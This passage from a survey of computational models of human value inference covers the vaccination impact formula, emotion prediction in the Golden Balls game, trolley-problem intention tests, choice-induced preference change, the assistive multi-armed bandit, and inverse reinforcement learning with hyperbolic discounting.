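Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(¬x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | ¬o)]

which is how much x matters, multiplied by how much o changes its probability.

Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam and no flu is worth 0. Vaccination cuts her risk from 0.20 to 0.05, and the needle is worth −2. Her expected loss from flu is 20 without vaccination and 5 with it, so the impact is 15 and vaccination is worth 15 − 2 = 13. If she is already immune, the impact is zero and vaccination is worth −2.

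The Bellman equation gives a different number because it measures everything that follows from a state. By that measure, being vaccinated is worth −2 − 5 = −7 both to Miriam and to someone whose risk was 0.05 all along, even though the vaccine did not lower that person's risk. De Font-Reaulx's formula gives 13 for Miriam and −2 for the other person. A planner can get the same figures from the Bellman values by subtracting the value of staying unvaccinated, which is −20 for Miriam and −5 for the other person, so the two methods can agree about what to do.

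Ordinary conditional probabilities can mislead here. If doctors vaccinate people with weak lungs first, learning that Miriam was vaccinated makes it more likely that she has weak lungs. The formula would then assign the vaccine a lower value because of her weak lungs, which the vaccine did not cause. De Font-Reaulx therefore proposes using computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator, which represents making o happen without changing any beliefs about what usually causes o. He would also replace P(x | o) with the probability that x would occur if o did, so that only causal connections count.

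### Limits of the formula

Consequences have further consequences, which a modeller can easily count twice. Suppose that flu is worth −60 in itself and brings a 0.5 chance of losing a week's pay, which is worth −80 and has no other cause. Flu is worth −60 − 0.5 × 80 = −100, as before, with the lost pay already included. Vaccination lowers the probability of losing the pay from 0.10 to 0.025. If the modeller also counts this as a separate effect, it adds another 0.075 × 80 = 6, and the vaccination seems to be worth 19 instead of 13.

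De Font-Reaulx's formula permits this mistake because it uses V(x), the full worth of each outcome, and he does not specify that the x's are only the direct effects of o. Listing only direct effects does not fully solve the problem, because the formula still gives "no flu" a worth of +40 for removing a 0.5 chance of losing 80. The difference between flu and no flu is then 140, and the vaccination again comes out at 19. The overcounting doubles with each further link in the chain.

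The modeller can avoid this by listing every later outcome but counting only its intrinsic worth. Vaccination then saves 0.15 × 60 = 9 in illness and 6 in pay, which comes to 13 after subtracting 2 for the needle. But adding up outcomes assumes that the worth of each does not depend on the others. If someone likes coffee only with sugar, the modeller would need to treat coffee with sugar as a separate outcome.

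The formula also takes intrinsic values as inputs and cannot derive them. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume, who says that a man may exercise for his health and want health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason why he hates pain. This hardly matters in the scorpion example, since nearly everyone values health. But de Font-Reaulx's examples of what people value also include a Liverpool goal and the preservation of the tiger. A person who will never see a tiger may want the species to survive for its own sake, and an observer could not infer that from the person's attitude to flu.

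De Font-Reaulx nevertheless rejects the idea that human values are irreducibly complex, and cites neuroscience that explains motivation in terms of expected-value calculations in a common currency. This evidence supports the claim that people work out what things are worth from their expected effects, but it does not show that people value only a few things for their own sake. The more things they value this way, the more of the generalization problem remains.

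Inferring an intrinsic value from an instrumental one is uncertain too. Miriam may get the shot because her employer requires it or because she visits an elderly aunt. Even if flu is her only reason, we can infer only a minimum for how much she dislikes it. With the numbers above, any reliable chooser who considers flu worse than about −13 would get the shot.

False beliefs make the inference even harder. Suppose Miriam thinks the vaccine cuts her risk only from 0.20 to 0.19. The vaccine is then worth 1 − 2 = −1 to her, so she declines it, even though she still values flu at −100. An observer who assumes she knows the true figures would wrongly conclude that flu is no worse than about −13 to her.

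An observer can predict Miriam's choices from her own beliefs, but it is less clear which beliefs to use when helping her. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it has negligible effects on his health. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should go by what this person wants or by what he would want if he knew better. Unlike a single utility for smoking, De Font-Reaulx's approach shows that the problem comes from the false belief, since correcting it changes the value of smoking but not the value of health.

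### Predicting how game-show players feel

Once an event has happened, people's feelings about it still depend on the alternatives. Psychologists link disappointment and relief to thoughts of how things outside a person's control could have gone differently. They link regret, guilt and embarrassment to thoughts of what the person could have done differently. (Regret is also evidence of what someone values.)

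In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) modelled how observers predict such emotions in others. They used a game from the British television show *Golden Balls*, in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each takes half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Splitting never pays a player more than stealing, yet real players split about half the time.

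The model first uses inverse planning to infer a player's preferences, and his belief about the opponent, from his choice. If the game were anonymous, the expected utility of his action a₁ would be

E[U(a₁)] = Σ π(a₂) [ω_M ν(Money − m) − ω_A ν(AI) − ω_D ν(DI)]

The sum runs over the opponent's two possible actions, and π(a₂) is the probability the player gives to each. Money is what he wins, and m is what he expected to win before he learned the size of the pot. AI and DI stand for advantageous and disadvantageous inequity, meaning how far he finishes ahead of or behind the opponent, respectively. The weights ω represent how much he cares about each of these, and ν is a logarithmic function that makes an extra thousand dollars matter less in a large win. The real game has an audience, so the model adds three weights for reputation. The player considers what viewers will infer about his preferences,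 and may, for example, split to avoid seeming greedy. He then chooses an action using the Boltzmann formula.

When the opponent's choice becomes known, the model evaluates the result in four ways:

- the utility the player achieved;
- the prediction error, or the difference between what he achieved and what he expected;
- how the result would have differed if the opponent had chosen otherwise, weighted by how likely he had thought that was;
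- how it would have differed if he had chosen otherwise, weighted by how likely he would have been to do so had he known the opponent's choice.

Suppose Arthur chooses to split a $100,000 pot, thinking there is a 0.8 chance that Bella will too. Setting aside the weights and the logarithm, he expects $40,000. Bella steals, so he gets nothing and his prediction error is −$40,000. If she had split, he would have won $50,000. If he had stolen, he would still have won nothing, so a model that included only his own winnings would give him no reason to wish he had stolen. But Bella would also have won nothing, instead of finishing $100,000 ahead of him, and that would matter to Arthur if he hates being taken advantage of.

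These calculations produce 19 numbers for each game, and the final part of the model learns how these numbers relate to 20 emotions. It was trained on ratings from 554 people, who each saw eight games, with a photograph of a player, the size of the pot and both players' choices, and rated what the player would feel. The researchers then tested the model on predictions by another 1,512 people about 20 players with short descriptions, such as a software engineer or a city council member. For these players, the model used other participants' ratings of what each player probably valued and expected.

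The table shows how well the model agrees with the observers, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure also penalises predictions that are consistently too high or too low.

| Model | All emotion ratings | Differences between individual players and a generic player |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Without inference from the player's choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
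| Money only | 0.663 | 0.116 |

The money-only model failed on envy, guilt, gratitude and respect, as expected. It also did badly on joy, because for a given pot, observers expected players who split and took half to feel about as much joy as those who stole and took twice as much. The last column is a harder test, since it requires predicting how different people would react to the same event. The full model did only moderately well on it, although the observers often disagreed about individual players.

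This is good evidence that people use inferred preferences to predict emotions. The evidence that they use counterfactuals is weaker, because neither simpler model removes only the counterfactuals. The money-only model also removes all the social preferences. The fitted weights for regret are also puzzling. The terms for what would have happened if the player had chosen differently have zero weight where they concern money or inequity, and small weights where they concern reputation. The largest weight is on a reputation term without a counterfactual. This may be an effect of the fitting method, which favours solutions with many zeros and can choose one of several overlapping terms. It may also reflect the game, because a player who stole when the opponent also stole would have won nothing by splitting. Observers still expected more regret from that player than from one who split when the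 opponent stole.

The model describes what observers expect players to feel, but Houlihan and colleagues did not test whether the players would feel it. The game also has only a few clearly defined outcomes. For instance, observers judged nearly every outcome surprising, so the ratings varied too little to show much about what people mean by surprise.

### From emotions back to beliefs and desires

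An observer can also infer a person's beliefs and desires from their emotion. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* calls this reverse appraisal. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* with a story about Grace, who learns that a plane has crashed on a route her colleague John often flies. She may want him to live or to die, and she may believe that he was on that plane or on a safe one. Participants learned whether John survived, saw Grace's facial expression, and judged what she had wanted and believed.

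In another story, Grace puts an unlabelled white powder in John's coffee, believing it to be either sugar or poison. The model for this story is

P(B, D | A, O, R₀, R₁) ∝ P(R₁ | B, D, A, O) × P(R₀ | B, D, A) × P(A | B, D) × P(B, D)

B and D are Grace's belief and desire, A is her action and O is the outcome. R₀ is her expression while she anticipates the outcome, and R₁ is her expression once she knows it. The action terms drop out for the plane crash because she did not cause it.

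When participants saw only Grace's final expression after the crash, they could tell what she had wanted but identified the right combination of belief and desire in only two of eight versions. When they also saw her earlier expression, they rated the right combination highest in all eight. If she first looks pleased and then upset, she must have expected something else to happen. Her earlier expression shows how she values an event that has not happened and may never happen, and participants needed this evidence to infer her belief. *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events* (Wu and Schulz, 2017), a related study of 122 children aged about five, found that when a character's expression stayed positive or negative throughout, the children inferred her desires but not consistently her beliefs.

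Looks of surprise helped less than one might expect. Participants could recognise surprise in the photographs, but when it was mixed with happiness or unhappiness, they thought Grace was about as likely to show it if her belief was true as if it was false.

Seeing Grace's action helped participants infer her belief and desire when the action fit them, but misled participants when it did not. In one version, she wants John to live, thinks the powder is poison, and puts it in his coffee anyway. He survives, and she looks pleased and surprised. Participants who saw only this final expression concluded that she had thought the powder was sugar. Seeing both expressions did not reliably correct this kind of error. Participants who saw both rated the right combination of belief and desire highest in only one of the four versions in which her action did not fit that combination. Wu and colleagues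 point out that people sometimes act against their desires, for example because of coercion or addiction. An observer who assumes that people act rationally will tend to explain such an action by attributing to the person a belief that would make it reasonable, even if the person does not hold that belief.

The researchers compared their model with one that ignores emotions and another that ignores the choice of action. The table shows how closely each model correlated with people's judgements.

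| Experiment | Full model | No emotions | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, final expression only | 0.954 | 0.147 | same as full model |
| Crash, both expressions | 0.953 | 0.114 | same as full model |
| Crash, both, with simpler expressions | 0.950 | 0.085 | same as full model |
| Powder, final expression only | 0.985 | 0.528 | 0.843 |
| Powder, both expressions | 0.950 | 0.379 | 0.893 |

In the last row, the difference between the full model and the one without the action is not statistically reliable. The full model's correlations are high, but the model did not calculate how a face depends on a mental state. Instead, the researchers gave it other participants' ratings of how plausible each expression and action would be for each combination of belief and desire. The results therefore show that the mental states people infer from faces are consistent with their judgements of which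 faces those mental states would produce. Houlihan and colleagues' model calculates more itself.

Wu and colleagues also tried a regression that predicted the judgements from features of the story and the face. On versions not used for fitting, its median correlation was 0.583, against 0.957 for the Bayesian model. This comparison may be weak evidence for the Bayesian model, because a regression that only adds up features cannot represent how a smile's meaning depends on whether John lives or dies. Relying on averages is also risky, since *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* presents evidence that people differ in how they combine a face with its context.

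### What an agent would have done otherwise

People often need to know which effects of an action the agent intended. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone who raises a hand and hits a person who has just stood up. Observers will blame the hand-raiser more if the aim was to hit the person than if it was to answer a question.

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, define intention by a counterfactual test. They represent the agent's decision as an influence diagram, a network of the available actions, their possible effects and the utilities of those effects. They find the plan with the highest expected utility and list the outcomes the agent can foresee if the plan succeeds. They then remove parts of the diagram and find the best plan again. The agent intends the smallest set of foreseen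 outcomes whose removal would change the plan.

The standard example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. If we remove the one person's death from the diagram, the agent still throws the switch, so the death is a side effect. If we remove the five people, the agent has no reason to throw the switch, so the agent intends to save them. In a variant, the side track loops back, and the trolley will still reach the five unless it hits the man on the loop and stops. The agent's plan now depends on hitting the man but not on his death, so the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. People judge throwing the switch less permissible in this variant, although the same number of people die.

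The test applies to whole plans, in keeping with Bratman's account of intentions as parts of plans. Suppose the trolley is heading for one person. Throwing a switch sends it towards five people, but a second switch further on can divert it onto an empty track. Throwing the first switch looks terrible unless the agent intends to throw the second.

Observers usually have to infer the agent's desires as well. If an agent diverts a trolley away from one stranger and toward two, people infer that the agent meant to kill the two, and judge the action highly impermissible. If the one person is the agent's brother, they infer that the agent puts loved ones first, and judge the action permissible. The model gives the observer prior probabilities for different desires and for social norms about family. It draws a combination at random from these priors, computes what an agent with those desires and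 norms would do, and keeps the combination only if that matches the observed action. The combinations it keeps approximate the posterior over desires, norms and intentions.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare three models for predicting moral judgements. One uses only the probability that the agent intended harm, another uses only lives saved minus lives lost, and the third takes a weighted average of the two. In the intention-only model, permissibility runs from 0 to 1. It is 0.89 if the observer is certain the agent meant no harm, but falls to 0.20 if the observer thinks there is an even chance that the agent intended harm. The lives-only model gives the side-track and loop cases the same score, since both save five people and kill one. In a large experiment, the researchers varied the number, location and identity of the people on the tracks. Kleiman-Weiner reports in *Précis for “Computational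 Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”* that the approach predicts detailed patterns in people's judgements of both intention and permissibility. He suggests that moral judgements may come in degrees, even when moral rules are absolute, partly because observers are unsure what the agent intended.

The definition depends on how the modeller draws the diagram. In the trolley example, the five people form a single unit. If each person is instead a separate unit with equal weight, removing any four leaves one life against one, which is enough to make the agent leave the switch alone. The smallest set then contains four of the five people, and it is odd to say that the agent intends to save only four. The model also leaves out the minds of the people on the tracks. Kupfer et al. (2026) note in *Mental states* that moral judgements also depend on matters such as whether the person affected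 consented.

### Causing and intending

A person can intend a harm without causing it, as Grace does when she puts sugar in John's coffee believing it is poison, or cause one without intending it, as the trolley agent does with the death on the side track. To judge people, observers therefore also need to decide who caused what. Tobias Gerstenberg, a psychologist who also co-wrote the trolley paper, developed the counterfactual simulation model to explain such causal judgements, at first for colliding balls. An observer who sees one ball knock another through a gate imagines the scene without the first ball and works out where the second would have gone. Because this mental simulation is imprecise, the answer is a probability. The more likely the second ball would have been to miss the gate, the more the observer considers the first ball a cause.

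The simulation tests whether the outcome would change without the action, while the test of intention checks whether the agent would still act if the outcome were not among her reasons. If Ann pulls Sally back from the kerb as a car approaches, she intends to save Sally whether or not the car would have hit Sally, but she saves Sally's life only if it would have. In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) combine causation and intention by basing moral judgement on both intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. They contrast this with the usual method in moral psychology of telling participants in writing what a character did and thought.

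Simulating a world without a particular person is harder than simulating one without a ball, because other people might have acted differently. Without Ann, Sally might have looked up, seen the car and stepped back. To decide how much credit Ann deserves, an observer has to predict what Sally would have noticed, believed and done, which again requires a forward model of Sally.

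## How people attribute beliefs and values to themselves

Sally seems to know her own mind without using a forward model. If someone asks whether she likes her job, she answers at once, and it seems to her that she has observed her attitude directly, in a way nobody else can. Some psychologists and philosophers think she has instead inferred it from her behaviour and circumstances, roughly as an observer would. If they are right, people infer what they want before they report it, and these inferences can be wrong for the same reasons as inferences about anyone else.

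### Introspection and self-interpretation

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that people learn their own attitudes by observing their own behaviour. In one of his examples, a man who is asked whether he likes brown bread replies that he must, since he is always eating it. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) traces this *self-perception theory* to behaviourism. Bem assumed that people have no direct access to whatever produces their behaviour. He thought they guess at the beliefs and desires behind it because others reward them for such explanations. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson went further in 1977. They argued that even when people correctly report why they did something, they have usually inferred it from a common-sense theory of why people do such things.

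Anyone who ate with Bem's man could make the same inference about bread, but people also know things about themselves that observers do not. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people have a single faculty for reading minds, which evolved for use on others, and that they have extra evidence when they apply it to themselves. Sally can hear her inner speech and feel her stomach sink on Sunday evenings, but she still has to interpret these signs, as she would a friend's remarks. When she hears "I should quit" in her head, the words might express a decision, a passing wish or a line she is trying out.

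In *Mindreading* (2003), Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argue that people have more direct access to their own beliefs. They propose a simple monitoring mechanism that takes a belief, such as that it is raining, and produces the further belief "I believe that it is raining", without using any theory of how minds work. This would explain how someone sitting still can immediately say what she is thinking, even though she has little behaviour to interpret. It also fits much of the evidence that people invent explanations for their actions, because a person can be wrong about what caused an action and still know what she believes and wants now. Carruthers points out that people who invent explanations also feel they have direct access, so the feeling is weak evidence of direct access.

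The dispute is mostly about what a person is thinking or wanting at the moment. Values are harder to introspect on, because they last for years and often don't affect what someone is currently thinking. A person asked how much she cares about honesty probably has to recall what she did when honesty was against her interests. That looks like inference, even if the monitoring mechanism exists.

### Drawing conclusions from one's own actions

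In Bem's example, the man learns something that may already have been true of him. Cushman thinks people often instead construct beliefs and desires that played no part in producing the action, and then adopt them. An infant who crawls to a ledge and pulls back does so by instinct, without any belief about heights. If she then explains her retreat by supposing that heights are dangerous, she is wrong about why she stopped, but the belief is true and she can use it in planning. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction".

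Cushman describes the process as inverse planning in which the actor is also the observer. The prior keeps the explanations sensible. Someone who recoils from a snake could explain it by supposing that snakes bite or that they shoot crossbows. Either belief would make recoiling a good idea, so the likelihoods are about equal, and only the prior makes biting the more probable explanation. He suggests that simpler processes may approximate this calculation, but does not claim that people carry it out.

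Someone who reasoned carefully before acting would learn nothing new by inferring beliefs and desires from the action, and treating the action as fresh evidence for the desire behind it would count that desire twice. Cushman's theory therefore depends on actions produced by instincts, social norms and habits, which contain information that reasoning lacks. In Fiji, for example, custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of the forbidden kinds are toxic, though people do not know exactly which or why. A mother who concludes from her own avoidance that the fish is dangerous can also keep it away from her baby or a sick relative. Cushman expects people not to draw such conclusions from obvious mistakes. Someone who jumps away from a rubber snake should dismiss the jump as a mistake and go on believing that rubber snakes are harmless.

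In this account the action comes first and the conclusion follows. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec, in their work on *self-signalling* (2003), let the expected conclusion influence the action. One way to write their model is

Total(x) = u(x, θ₀) + λ Σ P(θ | x) v(θ)

The first term is the ordinary utility of action x. It depends on the person's actual disposition θ₀, which affects what he does although he can't observe it. The second is *diagnostic utility*. The sum runs over the dispositions θ he might have, v(θ) is how good it would be to have each one, and P(θ | x) is the probability he would give it after seeing himself do x. The weight λ sets how much he cares about what he learns about himself from his action.

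Suppose a man is deciding whether to run in the rain, which would reduce his comfort by 3. He thinks there is a 0.5 chance that he is disciplined, which would be worth 10 to him, and λ is 1. If he assumes that disciplined people run in the rain 80 per cent of the time and others 20 per cent, running would raise the chance to 0.8 and staying in would lower it to 0.2. The difference is worth 6, so he runs. But he may realise that undisciplined people also run in order to think well of themselves. If they run 60 per cent of the time, the probabilities become 0.57 and 0.33, the difference is worth only 2.4, and he stays in. Bodner and Prelec consider both people who ignore this motive when they interpret their own actions and people who account for it.

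George Quattrone and Amos Tversky found behaviour of this kind in 1984. They told participants that a certain change in tolerance for cold water after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart. Participants then tended to shift their tolerance in that direction, and most denied having tried to. An observer who ignores diagnostic utility will misread such actions, and might conclude that the man in the rain enjoys getting wet.

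### Explaining choices they did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when they are asked to explain a choice they did not make. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In some rounds, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. In three others, he asked the same question but used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed the switch at the time in about 13 per cent of these rounds. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something, the figure was at most 26 per cent. The rest explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that their original choice did not have.

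This *choice blindness* is good evidence that people can produce reasons for a choice by looking at what they apparently chose. It is weaker evidence about values, because the participants had no stake in which stranger's face they preferred, and they may have had access to their reasons while choosing and lost it seconds later.

### Does choosing change what people like?

If people infer their preferences from their choices, making a choice should change what they like. Psychologists have tested this since 1956 with Jack Brehm's *free-choice paradigm*. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The chosen item usually goes up and the rejected one goes down. The best-known explanation is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people find it uncomfortable to have rejected something they like and relieve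 the discomfort by changing their opinion of it. Bem offered self-perception as an alternative.

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen (2010) argued that the design would produce this result even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings are noisy. Suppose a woman gives two posters a 7, although on average she would rate poster A at 6.6 and poster B at 7.4. When asked to choose, she will probably take B, revealing a preference that her first ratings didn't show. When she rates the posters again, her ratings will on average be 6.6 and 7.4. The chosen poster's rating has risen by 0.4 and the rejected one's has fallen by 0.4, although she likes both as much as before.

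Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated 10,000 free-choice experiments with fixed preferences. The simulated ratings of chosen and rejected items moved apart after difficult choices and hardly at all after easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts. Because this artefact requires no memory of the choice, it also undermines the finding that people with amnesia show the effect for choices they can't remember. According to *When Flexibility Is Stable*, Brad Sagarin and John Skowronski showed that the artefact shrinks as choices become more random, because a random choice reveals less about preference.

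Chen and Risen addressed this by adding a control group that rates the items twice and chooses only afterwards. Any change between this group's ratings must be an artefact, and any extra change in the usual group, which chooses between the two ratings, is an effect of choosing. They found no extra change in their first experiment and a marginally significant one (p = 0.06) in their second, which made the choice more important. Tali Sharot and colleagues instead made the choice unrelated to participants' existing preferences. They flashed nonsense strings for two milliseconds and told participants that they had unconsciously chosen a holiday destination. Participants came to like the place they thought they had picked more, but their ratings did not change when a computer chose.

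Izuma and Murayama combined four results from controlled studies and found that choice had an average effect on preference of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier meta-analysis had found an effect of 0.61. A later meta-analysis of artefact-free studies by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, concludes that the effect is real, but *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports no effect in an experiment where participants compared the items directly. The effect is probably real, but it is much smaller than psychologists believed for fifty years.

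Cushman rejects self-perception theory as a full explanation partly because people who have chosen an item are more likely to choose it again, which suggests that their preferences have changed and not just their beliefs about those preferences. But a later choice, like a later rating, may reflect a preference that existed before the first choice. Someone who slightly preferred poster B all along will tend to pick it both times.

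### Replies to Cushman

Several commentators on Cushman's article, including Stafford in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, argue that rationalization is too rare and weak to do what he claims. Cushman concedes that in the study by Sharot and colleagues, the supposed choice of destination changed later ratings by only 0.06 points on a six-point scale. He replies that experimenters design such choices to carry no information, so someone reasoning rationally about her own behaviour should learn almost nothing from them. A traveller who feels drawn to Greece in a travel agency, without knowing why, would have more to learn. This is a fair point, but it leaves the theory with little direct support, because he expects little effect in the experiments that best isolate the effect of choosing. He leaves measuring the useful kind of rationalization to future work.

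Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think that rationalization evolved to protect people's reputations. In their commentary on Cushman, they cite evidence that people feel less need to justify actions nobody has seen. They also cite a study in which having to give reasons made participants in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to. Each group moved towards the choice that was easier to defend in its own culture. Altay and Mercier think people then stick to their stated reasons because others would hold it against them if they did not. Cushman accepts that some rationalization serves a person's image, but holds that another kind improves their reasoning. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports choice-induced preferences in experiments with 189 infants too young to talk. This favours Cushman's view, because infants that young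 presumably have no reputation to protect.

Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach object to Cushman's account of habits. They argue that a habit that works already had a belief and desire behind it, and that one that misfires leaves nothing useful to extract. Cushman answers that people also acquire habits directly from reward, without forming a belief about why the action is rewarded. In *The rationale of rationalization*, Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020) raise a more radical doubt, asking whether beliefs and desires are themselves fictional. Cushman points to experiments in which people use a causal model to estimate the consequences of their options and choose accordingly. He has less to say against commentators who ask whether the desires people extract are good ones. Natural selection and custom favoured those desires under past conditions, and he grants that what was adaptive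 then may be harmful or immoral now.

### Helping someone who is still learning

The models in earlier sections assume that people know their own utilities and choose with occasional errors. If people are still finding out what they like, their choices and reports are evidence from observers who are also uncertain about those utilities. They may know their preferences better than anyone else does, but a machine has to account for the experience that knowledge comes from.

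Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, formalise the simplest version of this problem. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options, named after slot machines, each of which pays out with an unknown probability. The player learns these probabilities only by trying the options. Chan and colleagues add a robot. In each round:

1. The person asks for an option, based on what earlier options paid.
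2. The robot sees the request but none of the payoffs, and selects an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which option the robot selected and what it paid.

The aim is to minimise regret, the reward lost by not taking the best option every time. If the person already knows the best option and only occasionally requests another, the robot can supply whatever the person requests most often. It will make a limited number of mistakes on average, however long the game lasts.

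The same rule can fail badly with a learner. Suppose a woman's first cup of coffee is burnt, so she asks for tea from then on. A robot that treats her requests as settled preferences will bring tea every morning, and neither of them will ever find out that she would have loved coffee. Her mistakes reinforce themselves, unlike the random errors that Boltzmann choice allows for. A better robot usually brings what she requests most, but occasionally serves each option regardless of what she asks for, and does so less and less over time. Chan and colleagues prove that if she asks most often for whatever has been best so far, the pair's average regret falls to zero in the long run.

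They also trained robots to help simulated people choose among four options over 50 rounds. The table shows how much reward the robot added or lost.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option that paid, switches if it did not | +3.75 | −1.97 |
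| Takes each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot assumed that the learner knew what she wanted, the result was worse than offering no help in four of the five cases. (The small loss in the last row with the right model reflects imperfect training, since a robot could always obey.) In a separate test, a passive observer with the same mistaken assumption tried to infer the payoffs from five choices. For three of the five learners, its final estimate was worse than its initial one.

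The strategy in the second row, repeating whatever was just rewarded, works poorly for someone alone because it abandons a good option after one bad result. Surprisingly, with a robot's help its regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. Each request reveals the last result, because the person asks for the same option after a reward and a different one otherwise. The robot can therefore reconstruct everything she has seen and plan on her behalf. Across the strategies that Chan and colleagues tried, the more a person's early requests revealed about the best option, the lower the regret with help (a correlation of −0.82).

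These experiments simulated all the people with simple programs, and nobody knows which program real people most resemble. This matters because a robot with the wrong model of learning also often did harm. One extension, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), covers people who avoid risk and lets the robot see how variable each option's rewards are.

The bandit model also assumes that every option has a fixed payoff for the person to discover. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that preferences can depend on how one asks. Many people choose a likely small win over a long shot at a large one, but set a higher price on the long shot. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for one. If so, two ways of asking can give different answers without either mismeasuring an existing preference. The experiments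 on choice also suggest that if the robot brings the woman coffee to find out whether she likes it, and she comes to think of the coffee as her own choice, the robot may have slightly changed the preference it was trying to measure.

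## Inferring rewards from people who make mistakes

The robot that brought tea every morning failed because it had the wrong human model. Inverse reinforcement learning can fail for the same reason, since it also depends on a human model. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for it in 2000 and assumed that people act optimally. Their method takes a person's policy and a model of the environment, and searches for a reward function under which no other policy would earn more. Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere, so they added tie-breaking rules, such as favouring rewards that make the person's actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin.

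### From demonstrations to reward weights

In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues allowed for errors with *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*. The inputs are a model of the environment, a set of demonstrated paths, and a list of features that might matter to the person, such as minutes spent walking. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the algorithm has to find the weights w. If f(ξ) is the total of each feature along a path ξ, and actions have predictable results, the likelihood of the path is

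P(ξ | w) = exp(w · f(ξ)) / Σ exp(w · f(ξ′))

This is Boltzmann choice applied to whole paths, with β set to 1. When results are uncertain, the algorithm works step by step with a "soft" Bellman equation, which Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, write as

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

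The logarithm replaces the value of the best action with a smooth blend of all the actions. Starting from a guess, the algorithm then repeats one update:

new w = old w + step size × (average f in the demonstrations − average f the model predicts)

Suppose a woman can walk to work in 6 minutes by the street or in 10 minutes through a park, and takes the park on 8 days out of 10. For simplicity, the model fixes the weight of each minute at −0.5 and learns only the weight of the park, starting from 0. At first, the park route totals −5 and the street −3, so the model predicts that she will take the park 12 per cent of the time. She actually takes it 80 per cent of the time, so with a step size of 1 the park's weight rises by the difference, 0.68. The next prediction is 21 per cent, and the weight rises by another 0.59. It settles at 3.39, where the prediction reaches 80 per cent. The model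 outputs this single best estimate, which makes the park worth nearly seven minutes of walking.

As in the example of the apple and the orange, a false belief changes the inferred weight. If the woman wrongly thinks the park route also takes 6 minutes, the same walks imply a weight of only 1.39, equivalent to less than three minutes.

### Giving in to a donut

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, added false beliefs and a systematic bias to the human model. The bias is *hyperbolic discounting*. Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. An ordinary discount factor cannot produce this reversal, because it shrinks rewards by the same proportion for every extra day. Evans and colleagues instead divide a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient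 the person is:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using these expected utilities with d = 0. The equation also requires an assumption about a′, the action the person expects to take next. A *naive* person expects to weigh outcomes later as she does now, while a *sophisticated* person knows that whatever is close at the time will tempt her.

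For example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café six steps away. The shortest route passes a donut shop after four steps, and another branch of the shop is only three steps away in a different direction. Suppose that a donut gives her 10 at once and −8 a step later, that the café gives her 4 at once and 8 a step later, and that k is 1. Without discounting, the café is worth 12 and the donut 2. With discounting, her ranking changes as she walks:

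| Where Alice stands | Donut on her route | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.67 | 1.57 |
| One step before the donut shop | 2.33 | 2.60 |
| At its door | 6.00 | 3.33 |

If Alice is naive, she heads for the café but gives in when she reaches the donut shop. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, so she foresees that she would give in too and takes an eight-step route that avoids the shop. At the start, the café is still worth 1.24 to her from eight steps away, compared with 0.90 for the nearest donut.

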